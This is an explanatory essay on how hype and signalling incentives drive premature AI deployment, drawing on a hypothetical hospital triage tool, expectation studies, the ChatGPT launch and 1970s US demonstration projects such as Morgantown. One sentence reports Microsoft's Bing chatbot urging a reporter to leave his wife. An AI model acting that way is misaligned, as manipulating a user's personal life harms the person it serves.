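# How hype and showcase incentives drive premature deployment of AI systems

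## What is a showcase deployment, and when is a deployment premature?

Organisations sometimps put artificial intelligence (AI) systems into use before anyone has shown that the systems work well enough for the task. One explanation is that visibly using AI makes an organisation look advanced, which investors, voters, customers and professional peers tend to reward. An announcement also usually reaches them long before any test result does. It is often hard to tell whether this explains a given case, because an organisation may also move too early out of honest enthusiasm, fear of a rival or a wish to save money.

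A hypothetical example will help define both terms. A regional hospital buys an AI triage tool, a program that reads patients' symptoms and first measurements and ranks who should see a doctor soonest. In March, the chief executive presents it on stage at a national conference, using a dozen patient records prepared for the occasion, and announces that it will go live on 1 May. The vendor has tested the tool at two large city hospitals, but nobody has yet run it on this hospital's patients, who are older and arrive later in the course of an illness.

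### Demo, pilot and deployment

The conference audience saw a demo, in which the system was shown on cases the presenter had picked. Its purpose was to persuade. Innovation researchers call this an exemplary demonstration, as opposed to an experimental one, which tests whether the system works. A pilot uses the system on a few real cases for a fixed time, so that the organisation can learn something before committing. Deployment begins when staff use the system in their ordinary work and patients' treatment depends on it.

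If the hospital switched the tool on for every patient on 1 May, with no end date, that would be a deployment even if the hospital called it a pilot. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies, exempts pilots from its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI only if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under its definitions, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*, a temporary test in real conditions, run to gather data, does not count as putting a system into service as long as the tester meets the Act's conditions for such tests.

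Organisations commonly have AI systems that they can demo but don't use, and this gap is often healthy. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), based on 16 interviews at 12 companies, found that four had experimental systems more capable than any they had put into production. Human review kept the more capable systems out of production.

### Validated performance

The vendor's results from two city hospitals are evidence, but they fall short of validated performance. Performance is validated when someone free to report failure measures it in conditions close to real use, against a standard fixed beforehand. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a related definition in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), where validation means objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Because the use is specific, validating a tool for ranking young adults with injuries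 does not validate it for ranking eighty-year-olds with pneumonia.

People most often underrate the importance of testing a system in conditions close to real use. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) says that strong experimental results leave open how a surgical model will perform with other teams, workflows and patients. The best-known American example is a model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from Epic, the country's leading supplier of electronic patient records. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 when outsiders tested it, far below its advertised performance. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

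A team has to set the standard before it sees the results, because almost any system looks good on some measure and a team that chooses afterward will tend to choose a flattering one. OMB asks for a reviewer from within the agency who took no part in developing the system. This gives some freedom to report failure to the reviewer, who still works for the people who want the launch.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey of US hospitals. Of those using predictive AI in 2024, 71% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and another 11% said they had evaluated some or a few. Fifteen per cent did not know, even though the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital can count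 an evaluation that would not meet the definition above.

### Signalling value and hype

The conference may have brought the chief executive a newspaper profile, a warmer hearing from donors and easier recruitment of young doctors. These are examples of signalling value, which is what a deployer gains because others see the deployment, whether or not the system works. If the tool had ranked patients at random, the hospital would have gained the same rewards in March and kept them until somebody noticed. Businesses have the same incentive. Investors, partners and other stakeholders increasingly expect firms to demonstrate that they have adopted AI, according to *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026). AI washing is the practice of exaggerating or inventing one's use of AI.

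A showcase deployment is one that an organisation makes mainly for its signalling value. It is hard to judge whether signalling is the main purpose, because nearly every deployment has some audience. A hospital that talks proudly about a tool it has tested properly is doing nothing unusual.

Hype is collective, attention-seeking promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hypes*, identify urgency as a distinctive feature, with promoters stressing what people will lose by waiting. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, connects that urgency with fear of missing out. Pollock and Williams, who study the business of promoting technology, treat hype as a resource that organisations can learn to cultivate. Hype raises the signalling value of a deployment because the audience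 is already paying attention. It can also lead to deployment by convincing people that the technology works.

### When a deployment is premature

A deployment is premature when an organisation uses a system at a scale or level of risk that the evidence available at the time did not support. How much evidence is enough depends on what a mistake would cost, and a little arithmetic makes the point. Let *p* be the probability, on a fair reading of the evidence, that the triage tool will do better than the nurses' present practice. If it does, the hospital's patients gain a benefit *B*; if it does not, they suffer a harm *H*. Going live does more good than harm on average when

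*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, that is, when *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm from failure would be nine times the benefit of success, the hospital needs to be more than 90% sure the system will work. For a program that assigns staff parking spaces, where the harm might be a quarter of the benefit, it only needs to be more than 20% sure. This is why OMB tells agencies to keep risk management proportionate to the anticipated risk. Nobody will know *p*, *B* and *H* precisely, but *p* has to come from the evidence. If it came from the chief executive's confidence, no deployment by a sincere enthusiast would ever count as premature.

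The inequality compares going live with doing nothing, and those are rarely the only choices. Running the tool alongside the nurses for six weeks, while they ignore its rankings, might settle most of the doubt with little downside. If so, going live without that step may be premature even when *p* exceeds the threshold. But waiting can also do harm. If an epidemic overwhelms the nurses, current practice gets worse, so a tool that would have been premature in May might be defensible in December on the same evidence.

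This definition does not depend on how the deployment turns out, though outcomes are hard to ignore when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, even though the physician had known the same things and made the same choice in both versions.

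So a system can fail even if its deployment wasn't premature. Suppose the hospital tests the triage tool on its own patients for six months and the tool meets the agreed standard. A year after launch, a new virus brings in people with symptoms that are new to the tool, and patients are harmed. The hospital may deserve blame for slow monitoring, but the decision to launch was sound. A deployment can also be premature without failing. Suppose the hospital instead launches the tool untested on 1 May, and it happens to work well for the hospital's patients. That luck is dangerous, because the board will probably take it as proof that testing was unnecessary and skip it next time.

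Baron and Hershey grant that a bad outcome may tell an outsider something about what the decision-maker knew, and that it is reasonable for an outsider who knows nothing else to suspect a bad decision. This is why commissions of inquiry follow crashes. But they add that an outcome reveals nothing about what the decision-maker wanted. A failed deployment is therefore a good reason to examine the evidence the deployer had, but it is not evidence that the deployer wanted applause.

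### Four kinds of deployment

The table below sorts deployments by how much the deployer stood to gain from publicity and how well anyone had validated the system beforehand. It does not include outcomes.

| | High signalling value | Low signalling value |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong validation** | A tested system that its owner also shows off: publicity on top of evidence. | A tested system in quiet use, which outsiders seldom hear about. |
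| **Weak validation** | The natural home of the premature showcase, though sincere believers end up here too. | An untested system that nobody is watching: display explains little, and cost or convenience may explain more. |

A deployment in any of the four cells can succeed or fail. A place in the left-hand column does not establish a motive, since an organisation may gain signalling value it never sought. Not every deployment in the bottom row is premature. The car-park program, for example, is in that row but gives little cause for concern.

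### Rival motives

Calling a deployment in the bottom left cell a showcase requires ruling out at least five other reasons for deploying the system.

The simplest cause of premature deployment is sincere over-optimism. People believe the system works when it doesn't, or doesn't yet. Demand for a system can outrun the evidence for it even when nobody wants a showcase. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), written by the developers of a visual analysis tool, reports that several organisations were eager to use the tool months before its validation was complete. Nothing in the paper suggests that those organisations wanted to be seen using it.

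Competition for users also produces early launches. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a report from the SAE World Congress for vehicle engineers, describes practitioners' view that waiting indefinitely may put a firm at a disadvantage, but that recklessness damages trust. A firm competing for users needs people to keep using its product, so poor performance should hurt it sooner than it hurts a firm putting on a show. In practice, though, a big product launch tries to attract users and investors at the same time.

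AI deployed to cut costs tends to attract less publicity than a showcase deployment. Billing software, for example, leads to few invitations to speak. Chang and colleagues found that among US hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024. They relate the growth to a wider effort to relieve staff and lower operating costs.

Some organisations deploy in order to learn. Under a policy called iterative deployment, they release systems early and in steps so that use reveals faults and society can adapt. The engineers at the SAE congress also recommended learning through staged deployment. The motive is respectable, but deployers do not automatically learn from use. A running system generates logs as a by-product, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) centres on the conditions under which such data can support a claim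 about performance. A deployer who means to learn would presumably have decided in advance what to measure and what result would make it stop.

The last of the five rivals is convenience of purchase, which may be the most underrated. Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% got at least some of it from the company that already supplied their patient records system. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that in 2025 hospitals with Epic's records system were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than other hospitals, after allowing for size, ownership, operating margin and other differences. In a 2025 survey of 233 health systems, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, 80% said that existing vendors had a significant advantage over newcomers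 in piloting AI. A hospital that switches on a feature because it came with the software is hardly doing so for show, but it may still be deploying too early.

These motives can occur together, and hype strengthens several of them at once. The hypothetical chief executive may believe in the tool, fear competition from the hospital across the river, hope to spend less on nurses and enjoy the applause.

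### What evidence of motive looks like

The most direct evidence of a showcase motive is an internal document, such as an email in which someone writes that the system has to be live before a conference. Sworn testimony can be as good, because witnesses face penalties for lying and lawyers can confront them with the documents. Who set the launch date is weaker evidence, but often useful. A showcase motive looks unlikely if the clinical safety team chose 1 May because its tests would finish in April. It looks more likely if the communications office chose the date and the tests had to fit, although a rival's launch or the end of a budget year can fix a date just as firmly.

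Evidence of why a deployment was rushed is scarce. Internal papers and sworn statements mostly reach the public through lawsuits and official inquiries, which tend to follow harm, so premature deployments that turned out well leave almost no record of why anyone hurried. Routine disclosures don't supply the reason either. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires US agencies to report the problem an AI system should solve, its expected benefits, the date it went into operation and, for deployed high-impact systems, whether the agency tested it beforehand and whether an independent review took place. There is no field for who chose the date or why, so a reader of the inventory could learn that an agency deployed a high-impact system untested, but not the reason.

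People also manage what they let others see. Bareis and colleagues borrow sociologist Erving Goffman's contrast between "front region" performances and what the same people say backstage, in team meetings or the laboratory. In public, which is the front region, people nearly always say they are deploying a system to improve the service. Sometimes they have no hidden reason. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that because institutions reward ambiguous AI vocabulary, it can work strategically even when speakers mean what they say. The same could be true of launches. If a hospital promotes managers who announce new systems, its managers could announce them early without ever thinking of the announcements as displays.

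For that reason, it is often more useful to look at what people compromised on than at what they said. In most hurried projects, the test schedule eventually conflicts with the public date, and somebody has to change one of them.

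## How do promises about a technology become pressure to deploy it?

A public launch date is a promise, and it usually rests on a larger, vaguer promise that someone else made earlier. The audience had to believe that AI would transform hospitals before the hospital's chief executive could win applause for a triage tool. The sociology of expectations is the study of how such beliefs affect what people do now, whether or not the beliefs come true. Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, who surveyed the field in 2006, call expectations performative, meaning that they help bring about what they describe. For example, investors who believe a forecast put money into the technology, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Brown and Michael (2003) consider promises crucial to the momentum of many ventures in science and technology.

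### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's (1993) central claim in *Promising technology* is that promises turn into requirements, so that somebody has to deliver what people had said was possible. He followed a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. A community formed around membrane technology while it was still only a possibility.

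This process is called the promise-requirement cycle, and the triage tool can illustrate it. The cycle begins with a promise too general to test, such as that AI will shorten waits in emergency departments. The promise attracts resources, as a health ministry sets up an innovation fund, vendors hire engineers, and the hospital wins a grant. People who have paid for the promise then want something definite from it. The ministry asks for a tool in use by the end of the financial year, the doctors ask for a ranking within two minutes of a patient's arrival, and the regulator asks for evidence of safety. Later they all judge the project against these requirements, and its promoters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the original promise. Then the cycle starts again, perhaps with a promise about the hospital's wards.

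Anyone can see whether the tool is in use by the end of the year, but finding out whether it is safe takes months of data and someone qualified to interpret them. A hospital that cannot meet both requirements in time will be tempted to put deployment first, because the ministry can check it more easily.

A failed project does not necessarily relieve the pressure. Ruef and Markard (2010) distinguish expectations about particular projects, which change quickly, from expectations about a whole field, which last longer. If the triage tool disappoints, the board may drop the vendor but still believe that the hospital needs AI. Broad promises are especially durable because, as Belsunces Gonçalves points out, promoters of a technology with vague uses can rebrand it or change direction after a disappointment, which is harder with something as specific as insulin. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term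 "deep hype" for promises about artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a human can. These promises concern a future so distant and undefined that they are nearly impossible to check now, so judgement of them keeps being postponed.

### What hype supplies and what it costs

In later work, van Lente described three things innovators gain from hype. The first is legitimacy. A project that belongs to a celebrated field gets a hearing, and some protection from critics while it is still weak, in what van Lente and Rip (1998) call a "protected space". The second is direction. A hospital with forty possible projects and money for two can pick the ones everybody seems to think are the future. The third is coordination. A vendor trains its engineers, a university starts a course and a ministry drafts rules, each expecting the others to do their part.

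Honest projects need all of this help as much as dishonest ones do, but it comes with obligations. Logue and Grimes (2022), who studied investors seeking social as well as financial returns, call hype a short-term resource and a long-term risk, because audiences expect promoters to keep their promises. Once the vendor, the university and the ministry have planned around the triage tool, the chief executive also cannot postpone it without disrupting their plans. None of them has to be greedy or deluded. Each might privately prefer a delay but not want to be the one who asks for it.

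### Who makes the claims and who chooses among them

Firms and governments can support only a few of the technologies they are offered. In *Competing expectations*, Bakker (2011) examines how they choose, using the hydrogen car as a case. They have to judge claims about what each technology will become, rather than simply compare prices and performance, because an emerging technology has not yet reached its best.

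Bakker and Budde (2012) divide the people involved into enactors, who develop and promote a technology, and selectors, who decide whether to fund, endorse or buy it. Investors, industry analysts and adopting organisations are all selectors. The arrangement works only if selectors keep some critical distance, which is difficult for a deployer because it often plays both parts. A hospital, for example, is a selector when it listens to a vendor's pitch and an enactor when it describes the tool to donors. A chief executive who has promoted the tool to donors will find it awkward to go back to asking the vendor hard questions.

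Distance also shrinks when everyone relies on the same assumptions. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's book *After Hype* (2026), compares this with the subprime mortgage crisis, in which rating agencies and investors used the same flawed risk models and so confirmed one another's mistakes. An optimistic story is more likely to be challenged when several evaluators measure different things.

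Pollock and Williams also describe a loop that makes selection harder over time. When a company presents its technology as a radical break with the past, there is no track record from which to reliably estimate its chance of success. The usual measures start to look obsolete because they were designed for the old kind of product. Without agreed measures, bold claims are hard to refute, so more companies make them, which creates still more uncertainty.

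A vendor could do this with the triage tool by arguing that its rankings shouldn't be compared with the nurses', because the tool will eventually change how the whole department works. That might be true, since old measures sometimes miss what is valuable about a new technology. But a hospital that drops the old standard before agreeing on a new one can no longer validate the tool.

### Gartner's warning to buyers

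In 1995, Jackie Fenn of Gartner, a firm that sells technology research, drew up the hype cycle chart, which became a popular guide to this problem for buyers. The curve shows expectations rising to a peak, falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing gradually to a "plateau of productivity". In an interview in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, Fenn describes the original chart as "an adopter beware type of message". Companies that bought unproven technology in the excitement could fail badly. But Fenn also thought the serious threats to a company's survival probably came from moving too late, so from the beginning the warning was about waiting too long as well as buying too early.

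Over the years, the emphasis shifted from avoiding hype to making use of it. Fenn borrowed an existing Gartner classification in which clients identify themselves as aggressive, moderate or conservative. Aggressive companies can try more technologies earlier. The trough became a possible time to buy and get ahead of competitors who had lost interest. Older research had portrayed adopters as cautious people who wanted strong evidence, but Gartner's clients learned to think more like investors, weighing the risk of buying early against the risk of missing out.

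The evidence behind the chart is weaker than its popularity suggests. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that researchers have called it a folk theory, inaccurate and too simple, and have warned that it misleads decision-makers. According to Pollock and Williams, Gartner's analysts "haggle", "argue" and even "fight" over where to place a technology on the curve, which they see as a useful check on groupthink. It also means that a technology's position is a negotiated judgement, not a measurement. The curve suggests that recovery follows disappointment, but a buyer looking at a technology in the trough doesn't know whether it will recover.

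AI fits the chart particularly badly. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) suggests that a self-contained product such as a navigation system may roughly follow this path, but AI is a bundle of techniques that develop at different speeds and sometimes change names. One specialist told Galanos about choosing the title of a master's degree in 2000. "Artificial intelligence" was on offer but sounded old-fashioned, so the specialist chose "informatics". The technical work continued under other labels, and "artificial intelligence" later became a valuable label again.

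### What researchers have observed in AI

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) reconstructs how ChatGPT became a sensation after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. It draws on the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures in technology, and 86 New York Times articles. Bareis finds four elements. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, with OpenAI inviting users to "Ask me anything". Uncanny behaviour fascinated users and journalists, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife. Newspapers described a battle between technology giants. Prominent people predicted either salvation or catastrophe.

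Many of the people who built up the excitement were not selling anything. Bareis found that the New York Times used battle imagery more than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Google was still under pressure, though. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked there at the time, said that a profit-making company could not just let Bing take over from Google search. Politicians added to the excitement too. In a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

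The order of events for ChatGPT differed from van Lente's cycle, because it was already in public use when some of the most specific requirements arrived. Italy, for instance, banned it for about a month over privacy and let it return after changes. When anyone can open software in a browser, a company can release it before such requirements are set, and the product itself can serve as the promise.

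Bareis calls the launch premature, arguing that OpenAI released a system with the same false answers and biases as other language models of the time and accepted the risks in order to win market share. This reading relies on public material, which cannot settle what people inside the company intended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said instead that the company releases systems to gain experience of operating them in the real world. Known faults also don't make a launch premature by themselves, since a wrong answer may do a curious user little harm. Most of the excitement came after the launch, so it cannot explain the launch itself, though it can help explain why rivals hurried afterwards.

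Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK, mostly in 2017–2019, before the ChatGPT boom was in sight. They said that hype might harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. One said that researchers can also be sincerely too optimistic, because early work on a problem can go so well that success seems close before progress stalls. But exaggeration was not compulsory, and the owner of a company that makes robotic pets argued for building robotic tables and chairs instead of humanoids, because people expect nothing of a table and are delighted when it does anything.

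De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the hype*, found the same contradiction in healthcare. In 2020 they interviewed 18 scientists, 4 clinicians and 8 people from industry and care organisations. The interviewees were wary of the hype about AI and robotics but contributed to it when they needed investment. A senior data scientist linked the hype and the speedy adoption that came with it to a "tremendous amount of poorly designed systems". This is the closest any of the interviews come to connecting promises with premature deployment, but it is one person's judgement. The researchers also recruited the sample partly through personal contacts and included no patients or carers.

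There is good evidence that people exaggerate to win resources even when they know the dangers, and that one company's launch puts pressure on others. There is much less evidence that a promise caused a particular organisation to deploy too early.

### When belief has to come before evidence

Pollock and Williams argue that some inflated expectation is necessary for radical innovation. If everyone waited for proof that a technology was useful, nobody would pay for the work that might produce that proof. A new technology may be useful before anyone has had time to collect the data to prove it. It may improve only as people use it and adapt their work to it. Some technologies, such as the telephone, are worth little until many people have them.

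The economist Albert Hirschman made a bolder version of this argument in 1967, after studying eleven development projects. He observed that planners often underestimate both the difficulty of a project and their own ability to solve problems, so the two errors can cancel out. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand, because it hides the difficulties from people who would otherwise be too cautious to start.

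As an example with invented numbers, suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120, for a gain of 20. The cost turns out to be 150, and they would not have started if they had known. Because they are already committed, they look hard for a better use for what they have built, and the benefits rise to 190. The gain is now 40, twice what they expected. If they find no better use and the benefits stay at 120, they lose 30. If the optimism that led them to underestimate the cost also led them to overestimate the benefits, and these come to only 90, they lose 60.

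In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) warn about the last of these outcomes. They argue that over-optimism commonly hides both how high a project's costs will be and how small its benefits will be. Using a much larger sample than Hirschman's eleven projects, they found that this harmful pattern was common and the one Hirschman celebrated was rare.

A later study, *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, supports the same conclusion. It covers 2,062 public projects, including bridges, dams and railways, in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. According to ENR's *Study*, a construction magazine's account of the research, unexpected benefits did not on average make up for cost overruns. Projects with large overruns also tended to have large shortfalls in benefits, whereas if Hirschman's mechanism were typical, the projects with the worst surprises should often have produced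 the most ingenious solutions.

The differences between AI and dams don't justify launching AI early on a large scale. A defender of hype could reasonably object that software is far cheaper to revise than concrete, and that returns on new technology are so uneven that one great success may pay for a hundred failures, which an average over public works may not reflect. But if software is cheap to revise, a hospital can start with a small trial and doesn't need to deceive itself about the difficulty. And although an investor with a stake in every project profits from the one that succeeds, a patient whose hospital bought one of the failures gets nothing from a success elsewhere.

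The defence is therefore much stronger for funding a technology than for making people depend on it. The triage tool would not have been built unless somebody had believed in it before there was evidence, but running it alongside the nurses for six weeks requires no such belief. The hard cases are technologies whose benefits appear only after wide use, because a small trial would understate their benefits.

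### Why talk turns into use

The sociology of expectations explains quite well why a hospital feels it must do something about AI, but not why it would put a system into use when there are cheaper ways to respond. The board could publish a strategy, appoint a director of AI, or run a small pilot and publicize it heavily. Van Lente's cases offer limited help because they concern how technologies are developed more than how people decide to rely on them.

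Companies have also responded to similar problems in opposite ways. According to Bareis, Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and its compliance department shut the chatbot down after it gave false answers. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running despite similar faults. High hopes for conversational AI cannot alone explain the difference.

Pressure to deploy may come partly from the evidence that selectors ask to see. The analysts in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* check whether a start-up has paying customers, whether those customers have seen benefits, and whether any of them can serve as a public example. A strategy document can't meet these tests, so the vendor needs somebody who is using the product and may offer a well-known hospital generous terms to be the first. Logue and Grimes found that endorsements carry more weight when hard evidence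 is scarce. A customer who has already spent heavily on a system also has a reason to describe it as a success.

In this way a deployment can take the place of the evidence that should have come before it. But the same analysts also check repeatedly whether a company's proof is getting stronger, which gives a vendor some reason to test properly. Whether the vendor deploys early or tests first probably depends on how soon anyone would notice that the tool doesn't work, and on whether the people who chose the launch date would bear the consequences.

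## What do studies of demonstration projects show about going public too early?

From the 1950s to the 1970s, US federal agencies often tried to speed up new technologies by building them at or near full size, where potential buyers could watch them work. They paid for desalination plants, factory-made houses, driverless transit and a nuclear-powered ship. Politicians rather than engineers set the pace of some of these projects. Researchers later compared the technologies that caught on with those that didn't, and their work is some of the best evidence on what happens when an organisation displays a technology before it is ready.

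### Experiments and examples

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Demonstration Project as a Procedure for Accelerating the Application of New Technology* (1978) advises officials on when such projects are worth paying for. Robert Charpie, a company president, led the task force of executives, bankers and officials that produced it. The task force noticed that people used "demonstration" for two different activities.

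In an experimental demonstration, investigators take a technology from the laboratory into the field without knowing how it will turn out, and a failure that leads to a better design is a good result. The people who stage an exemplary demonstration already believe the technology works and expect commercial use to follow. Many of the buyers, investors and regulators in their audience cannot judge the technical details.

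| | Experimental demonstration | Exemplary demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Find out whether the technology works | Show others that it is useful |
| **Audience** | Sponsors | Customers |
| **Visibility** | Low | High |
| **Control** | Careful measurement and evaluation | Enough to be credible |
| **Setting** | Simulates the conditions that matter to the question | Full working conditions |
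| **Scale** | The smallest that gives the information | Large enough to resemble real use |
| **Management attitude** | Healthy scepticism | Optimistic assurance |

The task force warned against running an experiment as if it were an example. Publicity makes it embarrassing to stop, and full scale makes every design change expensive. A manager whose job is to reassure people has little reason to look for faults. The task force thought government was especially prone to this mistake because private firms tend to keep their experiments in the laboratory. It also worried that many energy "demonstrations" were really large experiments, while Congress and the public might expect commercial use immediately afterwards.

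Going public early can damage even a technology that turns out to work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978), a study for Congress, describes a plant in Freeport, Texas, that turned seawater into fresh water. Engineers were still developing the process while the plant was on show, and they kept interrupting production to improve it. They eventually got it working well, but potential buyers had taken the interruptions as a sign that the process was unreliable, and nobody adopted it.

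Validated performance requires conditions close to real use, as in an exemplary demonstration, but it also requires the people in charge to have the control and scepticism of an experiment. The chief executive's conference presentation had neither, but the hospital could get both by running the triage tool alongside the nurses.

### What the successful projects had in common

The task force took its cases from a study at RAND, a policy research institute. *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (Baer, Johnson and Merrow, 1976) examined 24 projects that agencies had run to promote new technologies for commercial use. The study measured success by diffusion, meaning that other organisations took up the technology. Seven projects led to significant diffusion and at least five ended close to failure.

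The successful projects tended to share six attributes. Engineers had solved the main technical problems beforehand, so the technology was "well in hand". Someone outside the federal government shared the cost and risk, and the proposal had usually come from outside it too. An industry already existed that could make, sell and buy the product. The planners had involved the people whose cooperation they would need later, including manufacturers, purchasers and regulators. Nobody outside the project had imposed a tight deadline.

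The RAND researchers rated technical uncertainty as high when nobody had tested a prototype or tried the technology in the field, or when it had basic problems with no clear solution. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, none of the projects with high uncertainty led to more than a little diffusion. All the others except Freeport led to at least some, unless they met institutional obstacles.

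Waiting might not have saved the uncertain projects. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that the well-understood technologies may have done better partly because people who understand a technology well can see when it has no advantage and drop it before the demonstration. That is still a reason to test first, because testing gives people the chance to cancel a bad project.

### What "political pressure" meant

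The U.S. Department of Energy's task force looked closely at the five most disappointing projects and concluded that political pressure was the basic cause of failure in all of them. But it used "political" for several different problems, only some of which involved haste.

Operation Breakthrough was the housing department's attempt to make homes cheaper through mass production. The editor of a trade magazine pointed out that the programme mainly targeted the shell of the house, and that even a free shell would lower the price of housing by only 10 or 12%. The warning had no effect on policy. More time would not have helped, because enthusiasts for innovation ignored figures that were available from the start.

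Dial-a-Ride, in Haddonfield, New Jersey, sent small buses to people's doors when they telephoned. It was supposed to cost less than a taxi, but it did not. The task force blamed officials for building a service from scratch instead of extending an existing taxi company, whose drivers earned less than half a bus driver's wage. Officials did this partly because the transit agency was unsure whether taxis were its business. This was a poor decision, but they do not seem to have made it to meet a deadline.

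The remaining three projects were a factory in Aberdeen, Washington, that made a protein concentrate from fish; a driverless transit system in Morgantown, West Virginia; and the Freeport plant. According to the task force, pressure hurried each technology into use before it was ready. The fish factory opened with many technical problems unsolved and closed within about a year, in 1972. But the task force thought consumers would probably have rejected its product even if the factory had worked.

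One comparison does support the task force's diagnosis. The task force cites a study of 200 industrial innovations that had faltered or failed, in which the main obstacle was technology in only 11.5% of cases and market difficulties in 27.5%. But it listed technology as an immediate cause in all five government projects. If firms do most of their experimenting in private, they probably find most technical faults before customers see them.

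### Morgantown

The Morgantown project shows in more detail how a public date can affect engineering. Much of this account comes from *Federal Research and Demonstrations in New Transit Technology*, which the Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote in 1975, before the system opened to passengers.

West Virginia University had three campuses in Morgantown, a town of steep hills and narrow streets, and students' bus trips between them took an hour. In 1967 Samy Elias, an engineering professor, proposed an automated transit system on its own track. Federal officials judged that the idea had little merit compared with other requests. Two years later the university had a new president, James Harlow, whose brother was counsellor to the US president. The local congressman, who chaired an important committee, helped a delegation from Morgantown meet the new transportation secretary, John Volpe.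 Soon afterwards the government approved money for a study.

Volpe wanted visible results. A senator had complained that transit research never seemed to produce any, and the head of the federal transit agency had told a hearing that his and Volpe's theme was "action". CRS thought the project's location in the congressman's district and its White House connection also made it attractive. Harlow later said that Volpe "wanted to put an apple on teacher's desk", though Harlow had reason to blame Washington for a project that had embarrassed the university.

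In 1970 the university asked for help with a system of six stations, 3.6 miles of track and 100 vehicles, at an estimated cost of $18 million. The transit agency took over management, and in September officials announced that the system would be running by October 1972, shortly before the presidential election. Experienced staff warned that two years was too short. The first systems manager, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, withdrew in July 1971 after disagreements with the agency. Boeing replaced it the next month and had little more than a year to meet the deadline.

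The agency had decided to develop the system at Morgantown instead of on a test track, partly to avoid paying to move it later. The schedule left no time for the usual tests of components and subsystems before manufacture. As a result, engineers found serious design faults only after installation and had to modify equipment they had already built. They also had to design all the parts of the system at the same time. By the time Boeing started on the vehicles, others had settled the design of the track and poured much of the concrete, so many decisions about the vehicles and controls had to fit around it.

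On 24 October 1972, officials dedicated the system at a heavily advertised ceremony that included a limited demonstration of what engineers had finished. By 1975 the project had cost $64.3 million and had three stations and 45 vehicles, about half of what was originally planned. The university did not want a system without a link to its medical centre, and the transit agency's new head said he would rather pay $7 million to remove it than $50 million for an extension he could not justify. By then Volpe was no longer secretary. An official can preside over an opening and leave office before anyone has to decide what to do with the result. The task force observed that senior officials' short terms encourage them to push projects toward completion on unrealistic schedules.

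CRS doubted that the election caused the whole overrun. Some observers told it that realistic scheduling and better management might have saved about $10 million, roughly a sixth of the total, but only if everything else had gone perfectly. The original estimate was also too low. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had raised the estimate for the full system to $37.4 million by March 1971, before most of the rushed work had begun. The transit agency later told Congress that everyone involved had mistaken a new kind of system for an assembly of familiar parts, and had been too eager to start. That sounds more like sincere optimism than showmanship, although needing a project by a certain date may make people more optimistic.

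CRS also suspected that the project might have achieved even less without the artificial urgency. Other parts of the agency's research programme had no such deadline, and there was little sign that they had done better. No senior engineer had been worried enough about the schedule to refuse to take part.

The system began carrying students in 1975, and by 1978 the task force reported that it ran reliably and that passengers were enthusiastic. Other places started asking for one, even though such systems did not appear to be worth the cost. The contract had required Boeing to run the system successfully for a week without passengers before handing it over. The ceremony and construction came too early, but there is no evidence that passenger service did. The rush raised the cost to taxpayers, and its main effect on students was a delay in service.

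### How far can these findings be trusted?

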